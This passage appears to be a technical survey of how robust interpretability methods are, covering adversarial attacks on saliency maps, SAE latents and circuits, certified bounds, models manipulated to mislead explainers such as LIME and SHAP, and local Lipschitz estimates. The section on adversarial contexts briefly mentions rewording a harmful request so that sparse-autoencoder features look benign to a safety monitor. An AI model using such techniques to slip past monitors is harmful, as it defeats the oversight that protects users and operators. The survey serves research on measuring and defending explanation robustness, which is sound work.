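# Measuring the robustness of interpretability methods by optimising over inputs

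## What it means for an explanation to be robust

Interpretability methods are techniques for working out how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Given a model and an input, they give an explanation, such as a score for each feature of the input or a list of concepts active inside the model. An explanation is robust if it stays roughly the same when a small change to the input does not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers measure this by searching among similar inputs for the one that changes the explanation most.

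*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons for wanting explanations to be robust. First, an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. Second, people can use a simple explanation in place of the complicated model to predict what the model will do with similar inputs only if the explanation also applies to those inputs.

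### Attributions, latents and circuits

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to the prediction. Suppose a bank calculates a loan applicant's credit score as 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt. The gradient, which is the rate at which the credit score changes with each feature, is (0.5, −0.8) and can serve as an attribution. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses the gradient as its introductory example. A linear formula has the same gradient for every applicant, but a neural network's gradient varies from input to input. For an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution scores drawn over the image form a saliency map.

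Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain what is going on inside a language model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite this vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps, encoding and decoding, as

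$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector from one layer. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offset $b_{enc}$ turn it into one number per dictionary entry, and the function $\phi$ sets most of those numbers to zero. Common choices for $\phi$ are ReLU, which zeroes the negative numbers, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest. The result is $z$, whose entries are the latents. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary entries. Multiplying $W_{dec}$ by $z$ and adding the offset $b_{dec}$ gives $\hat{h}$, the SAE's reconstruction of $h$.

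Researchers label a latent with the concept that seems to activate it, and the explanation of an input is the set of latents it activates. For example, an SAE might have only three latents, labelled "sport", "finance" and "weather". If the encoder values before $\phi$ are (2.1, −0.1, −3.0), ReLU gives $z$ = (2.1, 0, 0) and the explanation is "sport". An edit to the text that moved the middle value from −0.1 to 0.2 would add "finance" to the explanation.

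A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim accounts for its behaviour on a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to identify the recipient in a sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a typical prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be continued with "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The "name-mover" heads are responsible for producing "Mary", and the "S-inhibition" heads for suppressing "John". To test a circuit, researchers fix every component outside it at a constant value and compare the output with that of the whole model. This is called patching.

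### From adversarial examples to attacks on explanations

The search for inputs that change an explanation grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them by looking for the small image change that maximised a network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

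*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered a much quicker recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The loss $J$ measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is about input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The sign of its gradient at each pixel gives the direction in which the loss grows, and the method shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. A maxout network, a type of neural classifier, misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

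Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the same kind of search to change the saliency map while keeping the predicted label fixed. In notation close to that of Baniecki and Biecek, an attack on a model $f$'s prediction for an input $x$ is a search for a nearby $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$. An attack on an explanation $E$ is a search for a nearby $x'$ with $E(x') \neq E(x)$ and $f(x') \approx f(x)$.

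### The general problem

Turning that idea into a score means asking how large the change in the explanation can get:

$$\max_{x'} \; D(E(x), E(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x') \approx f(x).$$

Here $D$ is a distance between explanations and $d$ is a distance between inputs. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the search may make to the input. The last condition is the side constraint. An explanation is robust if the maximum is low.

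Computing a value from this formula requires choosing the explanation, the distance between explanations, the distance between inputs, the side constraint and the solver. Each choice can affect the result. For example, suppose an attribution over two features changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The Euclidean distance between the two is only about 0.03, but under a measure that compares only which feature ranks first, the change is a complete reversal.

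Measuring the distance between inputs raises similar problems. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues cap the change to any single pixel. For text, Li and colleagues count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the search inserts, deletes or replaces. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small limit on token changes does less to preserve an input's meaning than a small limit on changes in pixel brightness.

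Gradient-based search is the natural choice for this optimisation when the explanation is a smooth function of the input. Many explanations are not smooth, and some are slow to compute, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treated the interpretability method as a black box and used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial point. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, and only 40 for the slowest methods.

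The formula needs a small adjustment for circuits. Researchers usually propose one circuit for a whole task, so there is no new explanation at $x'$ to compare with the old one. Instead, the natural quantity to maximise is the gap between the circuit's output and the model's output at $x'$. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a circuit input-robust if this gap stays below a set tolerance throughout a region of inputs.

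If a changed image makes the model answer "cat" instead of "dog", the explanation should change too, and that change shouldn't count as fragility. The side constraint that the label stay fixed excludes the obvious cases, but a model can reach the same label through a different computation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer tracing a bug wants to see every influence on the output, including the model's erratic reliance on background noise. Someone trying to learn about the phenomenon behind the data wants only the stable influences, and might reasonably demand an explanation that is more stable than the model.

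*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) uses a stricter definition of failure, under which a method is robust if no adversarial perturbation can decouple the explanation from the prediction. Only changes that make the explanation wrong count as failures. This definition is arguably closer to what users care about, but applying it requires an independent way of knowing the right explanation.

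### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from certificates

For most networks, nobody can compute the maximum exactly. An attack searches for the worst permitted input, and the largest change it finds is a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate proves that no permitted input changes the explanation by more than a stated amount, which gives an upper bound.

A model with one input feature illustrates both. Let $f(x) = 2x^3 - 3x^2 + 6$, and let the model answer "yes" whenever $f(x)$ is positive. The explanation is the gradient, $E(x) = 6x^2 - 6x$. At $x = 0$ this equals 0, so the feature appears to have no influence. With a budget of 1, $x'$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the model answers "yes" throughout that range. The task is to maximise $|6x'^2 - 6x'|$.

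Suppose an attack starts at $x' = 0.1$ and keeps moving in whichever direction increases the change. It stops at $x' = 0.5$, where the change is 1.5, because the change is smaller on either side. An attack that starts at −0.1 instead reaches $x' = -1$, where the change is 12. A researcher who ran only the first search would have understated the largest change by a factor of at least eight. Permitted inputs produce both changes, so the true maximum is at least 12. It could be higher even if further searches found nothing larger.

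The slope of $E$ is $12x - 6$, which never exceeds 18 in size between −1 and 1, so the explanation cannot change by more than 18 over a distance of at most 1. Bounding each term separately gives a tighter upper bound. The term $6x'^2$ lies between 0 and 6, and $-6x'$ lies between −6 and 6, so their sum lies between −6 and 12. The better attack found a change of 12, so the true maximum is exactly 12.

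The side constraint can change the maximum. If the 6 in $f$ is changed to a 4, the model switches to "no" just left of $x' = -0.91$. The constraint then excludes that part of the range, and the maximum falls to about 10.4. The upper bound of 12 does not depend on the side constraint, so it is still valid, but it is no longer tight.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) applies much the same range arithmetic to real networks. The method gives each input feature an interval and carries the intervals through the network's forward pass, then through the backward pass that computes the gradient. The result is a box that provably contains every gradient an attacker could reach. This takes only about as much compute as four forward passes, but the box also contains gradients that no permitted input produces, so the bound can be loose.

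*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to an image many times, computes a saliency map each time, and certifies a pixel as important if it is among the top-scoring pixels in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the maps. The certificate covers every image change of Euclidean length below $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. The guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level and applies to the smoothed map obtained from the noisy images, not to the original map.

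*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) relies on a first-order Taylor series, which leaves out curvature, so its bound is better read as an estimate than as a proven upper bound.

An attack can therefore show that an explanation is fragile, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust. Li and colleagues ran their attacks on a single graphics processor and expect that more computing power would make the attacks stronger, so the fragility they measured is a minimum. Wicker and colleagues add that a defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against one designed with that defence in mind. Certificates have the opposite weakness, because a loose one can fail to prove that an explanation is stable even when it is.

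### Changing the model instead of the input

The work described so far keeps the model fixed and varies the input, but a separate line of work changes the model instead. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) fine-tuned three image classifiers with the usual penalty for wrong labels and an added penalty that pushed their saliency maps towards a misleading pattern. One version made the maps highlight the border of the picture wherever the object was. Another swapped the maps for elephants with those for fire trucks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by only about 2%, or 1% when counting a label as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses. An input attack has to be computed separately for each picture, whereas these models produced misleading maps across the whole validation set.

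LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, query a model on many altered copies of an input and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. The altered copies tend to look unlike real data, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this difference. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered copies from real data, then built a classifier that used only race on real records and switched to an irrelevant feature whenever the detector recognised an altered copy. They tested it on several datasets, including COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive attribute as important. A search over inputs might well miss this deception, since the attributions could hide the use of race for every neighbouring defendant and so be stable but false.

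Explanations can also vary with the random seed used in training, even without any manipulation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features.

### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

How much robustness matters depends partly on who is using the explanation and what they want. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, where everyone involved has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A team debugging its own model is in a cooperative context, while a bank that must explain a refused loan is in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision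 and the bank would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

Robustness may be useful even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who examines the region of a pathology image that a saliency map marks as the reason for a cancer diagnosis. If a visually identical image with the same diagnosis produced a map that marked a different region, the doctor would have little reason to trust either map. Measurement error alone could cause the difference. In such settings, the change under ordinary noise probably matters more than the worst case, and a worst-case score may be too pessimistic.

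When there is an opponent, the worst case is what matters. Bordt and colleagues consider an opponent who provides the explanation, such as a bank explaining its own decision. Li and colleagues extend the idea to users who write the input, for example someone who words a harmful request so that the SAE latents look benign to a safety monitor. Robustness to input changes directly addresses that threat. It offers much less protection against the bank, which controls the model and can choose among explanation methods that give different answers for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable for disputes over such decisions, and a better robustness score would not remove the bank's freedom to choose.

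## Changing a saliency map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to set out the search for a misleading explanation as a full optimisation problem. They posted their paper online in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. The simplest explanation they attacked was the gradient of $S(x)$, the score a classifier gives its predicted class before it converts scores into probabilities. They took the size of the gradient for each feature and divided it by the total:

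$$E(x)_j = \frac{|\nabla_x S(x)_j|}{\sum_i |\nabla_x S(x)_i|}.$$

Because of the division, only relative importance counts. A change to the image that doubled every gradient would leave $E$ exactly as it was.

The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image to maximise $D(E(x), E(x+\delta))$ without changing the predicted label, as in the general problem above. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value.

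### How the search works

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The top-k attack finds the $k$ features that score highest on the original image and lowers their combined score. The targeted attack raises the combined score of a region that the attacker chooses, such as a patch of sky. The mass-center attack treats the scores as weights, finds their balance point $C$ and moves it as far as possible. For a changed image $x'$, the three quantities to maximise are

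$$-\sum_{i \in B} E(x')_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in A} E(x')_i, \qquad \|C(x') - C(x)\|_2,$$

where $B$ is the original top-$k$ set and $A$ is the chosen region.

All three attacks start from the original image and repeat the step

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$, much as the fast gradient sign method does to cause prediction errors. The algorithm then clips any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount. After the last step, it returns the image with the highest $D$ among those that kept the original label. The requirement to keep the label therefore affects which image is returned but not the steps.

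There is a technical obstacle. $E$ already contains the first derivative of $S$, so the gradient of $D$ involves second derivatives. Most image classifiers use ReLU units. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the gradient of $D$ is zero and the search cannot move. Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by swapping ReLU for a smooth approximation, softplus, when they compute the steps:

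$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z}).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve is to ReLU. The attacks still work when the finished image is tested on the original ReLU network.

### Results on photographs and training examples

For the main experiment, they sampled 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly. They ran each attack for 300 steps of size 0.5 against the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at many points (here 100) on a straight line from a reference image to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes importance backwards through the network according to how far each unit's activation is from its value on the reference image.

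The baseline attack moved every pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. With $\epsilon = 8$, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced the overlap much further, without changing any predicted label or much affecting the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

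The overlap figures make random noise look more damaging than it is. If a highlighted pixel drops out of the top 1,000 and its neighbour takes its place, the overlap falls but a viewer sees no difference. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random signs largely preserved the maps' overall shape. They found that movement of the balance point matched visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did. The mass-center attack, which maximises that movement, produced the most visible changes.

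They give no average for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region. In one example, SqueezeNet correctly labels a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the attack, but the attack shifts the highlighted region in all three saliency maps to a cloud above the truck.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring training examples instead of pixels. The method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the trained parameters twice, once on the test example ($u_t$) and once on a training example ($u_i$). The influence of the training example is then

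$$-u_t^\top M^{-1} u_i.$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The influence estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training example had more weight. Only the first factor depends on the test image, so a single signed-gradient step is enough for an attack. The researchers retrained the last layer of a larger classifier, InceptionNet v3, on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers.

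They tried the attack on 200 test images, to reduce the influence of the three most influential training examples. At a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random signs changed the scores much less here, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 at a budget of about 10. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network's confidence that the picture showed a sunflower had increased.

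### The argument from high dimension

Ghorbani and colleagues put the success of their attacks down to the curvature of the network and the number of input features. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ with respect to the input. A linear model $S = w \cdot x$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so $H = 0$ and no attack can succeed. The next simplest model passes $w \cdot x$ through a curved function $g$, so that $S = g(w \cdot x)$. The chain rule gives

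$$\nabla S = g'(w \cdot x)\,w, \qquad H = g''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top.$$

Dividing the change in the gradient of feature $i$ by its original value gives the relative change:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot \delta)\,w_i}{g'(w \cdot x)\,w_i} = \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\,(w \cdot \delta).$$

An attacker who can move each feature by at most $\epsilon$ maximises $w \cdot \delta$ by choosing $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

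This sum grows with the number of features even if the Euclidean length of $w$ is fixed. Suppose that length is 1, all the weights are the same size, $g''/g' = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. With 100 features, each weight has size 0.1, $\|w\|_1$ is 10 and every gradient changes by 10%. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 features, so each weight has size about 0.0026, $\|w\|_1$ is about 388 and the formula gives a change of 388%. A first-order approximation is not accurate for a change that large, but the trend is clear. Random signs change the gradients far less, typically by about 1% for both numbers of features, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

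The growth comes from limiting each feature separately. A limit of 0.01 per feature lets $\delta$ have a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 with 100 features and 3.9 with 150,528. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) analyse the same one-layer model using Euclidean distance. They show that the gradient changes by at most $\sup|g''| \, \|w\|_2^2 \, \|\delta\|_2$. This bound does not grow with the number of features if the lengths of $w$ and $\delta$ are fixed.

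The argument also has a gap. The final expression for the relative change contains no $i$, so it is the same for every feature. If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an attack raises $g'$ from 1 to 1.5, the gradient changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 1.2). Ghorbani and colleagues divide each score by the total, which gives (0.43, 0.57) before and after the attack. The normalised score of feature $j$ is $|w_j| / \|w\|_1$ at every input where $g'$ is not zero, so no perturbation can change it. The model they present as the simplest one open to attack is therefore perfectly robust by their own measure. The bound from Bhusal and colleagues likewise describes only a rescaling of the whole map.

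### Why a second layer is needed

The one-layer model has another limitation, which Ghorbani and colleagues do point out. Moving along $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is also the quickest way to change the prediction, so the attack would interfere with its own side constraint. Both problems go away with a second layer. Let

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j.$$

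The gradient is now a mixture of several weight vectors, and a perturbation can change the proportions.

For example, take two features and $S(x) = \mathrm{softplus}(x_1) + \mathrm{softplus}(x_2)$, with $\beta = 1$. At (0, 0) the score is 1.386 and both slopes are 0.5, so each feature gets half the importance. At (0.84, −1.58) the score is still 1.386, but the slopes are 0.70 and 0.17, so the first feature gets 80% of the importance and the second 20%.

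In their appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues consider the case where the weight vectors are all orthogonal. The perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that changes the gradient most then points along a single weight vector, $w_k$, where $k$ is the hidden unit with the largest value of $|v_k \, g''(w_k \cdot x)| \, \|w_k\|_2^2$. The direction that changes the prediction fastest is the gradient, which combines the weight vectors of all the contributing units, so the two directions generally differ. The researchers also measured the angle between them for 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and conclude that fragility of the saliency map can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction.

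The appendix does not discuss the number of features again, but the earlier argument can be fixed. The perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)$ changes $w_k \cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|w_k\|_1$, which is 388$\epsilon$ in the photograph example. For a hidden unit with unrelated weights, it changes $w_j \cdot x$ by only about $\epsilon$, so one part of the gradient changes far more than the rest, and dividing by the total no longer removes the difference.

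Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet images and take this as support for the view that dimension matters, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 features. The comparison is weak evidence because the CIFAR-10 experiment used a different network and counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels instead of the top 1,000 of about 50,000, which raises the overlap expected by chance from 2% to 10%.

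Ghorbani and colleagues also suggest training networks to have stable gradients, based on a bound that multiplies one factor per layer. Each factor is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the largest rate at which the slope of its activation function can change. This bound cannot be right as stated. A linear layer has a constant slope, so its factor is zero and so is the product, which would mean the gradient never changes. The second layer in the example above is linear, yet the gradient in that example changes a great deal. They call the calculation "suggestive rather than conclusive", but the only reason they give is that such bounds are rarely tight.

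### Matching a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried to reproduce a complete target map $E_t$, pixel by pixel. Starting from the original image, they used gradient descent to minimise

$$\|E(x') - E_t\|^2 + \gamma \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2.$$

The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, replaces the side constraint with a penalty on changes to the network's whole output, not only the label. The formula contains no perturbation budget. Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how much each image had changed, so their results show that such manipulation is possible but do not give the largest change in the saliency map within a given budget.

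They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, another image classifier, with 100 images per method. The methods included the simple gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction's score backwards through the layers and shares it among the inputs at each step. For each test, they drew two photographs at random and altered the first until its map resembled the map of the second. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog came to resemble the map for a picture of a cat. The maps closely matched their targets for all six methods. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks.

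Dombrowski and colleagues explain this using the surface of all inputs that give the same output for the predicted class. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so if the gradient turns sharply as an attack moves along the surface, the surface must be curved. For example, for $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the inputs with equal output form circles, and the gradient points outwards from the centre. On a circle of radius 0.1, moving a quarter turn from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), a distance of 0.157 along the curve, shifts all the importance from the first feature to the second while the output stays at 0.01.

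Their theorem makes this exact for softplus networks. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs on the same surface. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \leq |\lambda_{max}| \, d_g(p, p_0) \leq \beta C \, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature in the region, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a sum with one term per layer, which avoids the problem of the product bound above. It then divides by the smallest gradient length in the region to bound the curvature, and adds up how much the gradient turns along the path. Two very similar images can have very different maps because the surface bends sharply or because the path along it is much longer than the straight line between them.

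The factor $\beta$ controls how sharply each unit bends. In the two-feature example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 100 lets the same shift in importance happen at (0.0084, −0.0159), a hundredth of the distance away. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the units become ReLUs and the bound becomes infinite, so it gives no guarantee for ReLU networks. The proof also covers only the gradient method.

The theorem suggests a defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. They keep the original network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy of it that uses softplus with $\beta$ around 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were considerably harder to attack directly. For a one-layer network, they prove β-smoothing equivalent to SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. β-smoothing needs one forward and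 one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer asked whether a map computed with different activation functions still explains the original network, and proposed comparing smoothed and ordinary maps on unattacked images. Dombrowski and colleagues report in their supplement that gradient maps look more like LRP maps as $\beta$ falls. Smoothing therefore changes the explanation itself, and greater stability alone cannot show whether the new map is more faithful.

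### Is the method or the network fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency methods are broken. The gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, so if the two maps differ, the sensitivity has really changed. This is true by definition for the simple gradient, and it implies that the remedy is a smoother network.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) report some evidence for this view in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier with penalties of varying strength on the gradient of its loss. The harder it was to change a network's predicted label by perturbing the input, the more closely its saliency maps resembled the input image, though a map can resemble the image without being stable.

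Bhusal and colleagues measured how adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, affects the stability of saliency maps. The maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. However, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, and the maps did worse on relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, this score rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). Adversarial training is designed to reduce changes in the output, so part of the rise may come from dividing by a smaller number. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training reversed much of the rise in this score on FMNIST, a set of clothing images, but almost none of it for gradient maps on CIFAR-10.

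Fragility depends on the interpretability method as well as the network. Integrated gradients was harder to attack than the simple gradient on the same SqueezeNet, and β-smoothing increased robustness without changing any predictions.

Another argument against the gradient is that it can depend on how a model behaves on inputs that never occur. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function's values on the surface where the data lie do not constrain its slopes at right angles to that surface. Suppose the second of two features is zero in all real data. The models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ then agree on every real input, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). The second gradient is correct, but most of it describes the model's response to a change that never occurs in real data.

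Whether the method is at fault therefore depends on what the map is for. If the map is meant to measure sensitivity at one point, the gradient is accurate and the network is fragile. If it is meant to explain why the network chose "trailer truck", a map that moves to a cloud after an invisible change to the image does this poorly, even if the gradient is correct at both images. The search's score depends on both the network and the method, so researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed to separate their effects. The same difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders.

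### Attribution attacks in 2025 and 2026

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are old networks, so the results above are weak evidence of how fragile explanations of current models are. Later researchers have extended the attacks to transformers, the architecture behind most recent models, and to settings where the attacker has less access.

The method in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only a model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. Given a picture of a dog, it finds the class the model ranks second, perhaps "cat", and takes an image the model confidently assigns to that class. It then blends the cat image's most important pixels into the dog picture at a weight of 3% to 15%. This single step changed explanations more than Gaussian noise did on both ResNet-18, an older network, and a vision transformer, with a larger effect on the transformer. But noise is an easy baseline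 to beat, and the blended pixels are real evidence for "cat", so a saliency map that changes in response to them may be correct for the new input.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP divides an image into patches, and its saliency map shows how closely each patch matches a word such as "bench". The attack changes the image so that its patches match a different word, such as "ground", more closely, while a penalty keeps the predicted label the same. To compare the top patches before and after the attack, they divide the number in both sets by the number in either. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, this ratio ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, so between 62% and 93% of the top patches remained top patches. These changes are much milder than those Ghorbani and colleagues found, although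 the maps are also much coarser.

Babadi and Karimipour also tested the attack without the part of the objective that targets the explanation. This should have made the map change less, but the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the map changed more. They describe this version as barely changing the map. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from that part of the objective.

Some recent summaries overstate the early results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) combines the findings of Ghorbani and Dombrowski into the claim that, for typical inputs, a small perturbation can change the attribution by an arbitrarily large amount while barely changing the prediction. It explains the cause in ReLU networks well and briefly. The prediction is piecewise linear, so the gradient is piecewise constant and the map changes abruptly when the input crosses from one linear piece to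 another. But Ghorbani and Dombrowski both analyse normalised maps, which can change only by a limited amount. Two sets of non-negative scores that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, and two gradients of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Neither paper proves that an attack exists for every typical input.

Other researchers have sought guarantees of robustness. In 2025, Anani and colleagues still described attribution maps as "highly non-robust". They compared certified versions of 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes, had the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. LRP was one of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated, but the certificates cover only its smoothed maps. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue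 and colleagues (2025) object that earlier certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee very little. They offer a probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method, and find that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability.

Training can also target the explanation directly. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise a network when its saliency map changes under attack, and again when the map strays from regions a person would consider relevant. They add the second penalty because even a very stable map can point to a misleading region.

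## The local Lipschitz estimate for LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

The attacks on saliency maps follow the gradient of the explanation, which LIME and SHAP do not supply. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a score that would work for any attribution method, so they adapted a standard idea from calculus. An explanation $E$ is locally Lipschitz at an input $x$ if there is a constant $L$ such that, for every $x'$ within some radius of $x$,

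$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the explanation can change per unit of change in the input. The usual, global definition requires one $L$ for the whole input space. This definition was rejected because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs.

Nobody usually knows $L$ in advance, so they estimate it separately for each input by searching for the worst neighbour:

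$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

Unlike the general problem, the local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, so a modest change in the explanation counts heavily if a tiny change in the input causes it. Max-sensitivity, a later measure, leaves out the division. The local Lipschitz estimate also has no side constraint. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say they are interested in input changes too small to affect the prediction much, but the search does not enforce this.

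Small continuous changes make little sense for categories such as the type of a criminal charge. For such data, the estimate is the largest ratio found by comparing $x$ with the other examples in the dataset that lie within $\epsilon$ of it. This version needs no search, but it cannot detect instability at points between the available examples.

### Computing the ratio for one pair of points

LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of an input, giving more weight to copies closer to the input, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

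SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature joins a subset $S$ of the others, averaged over all subsets:

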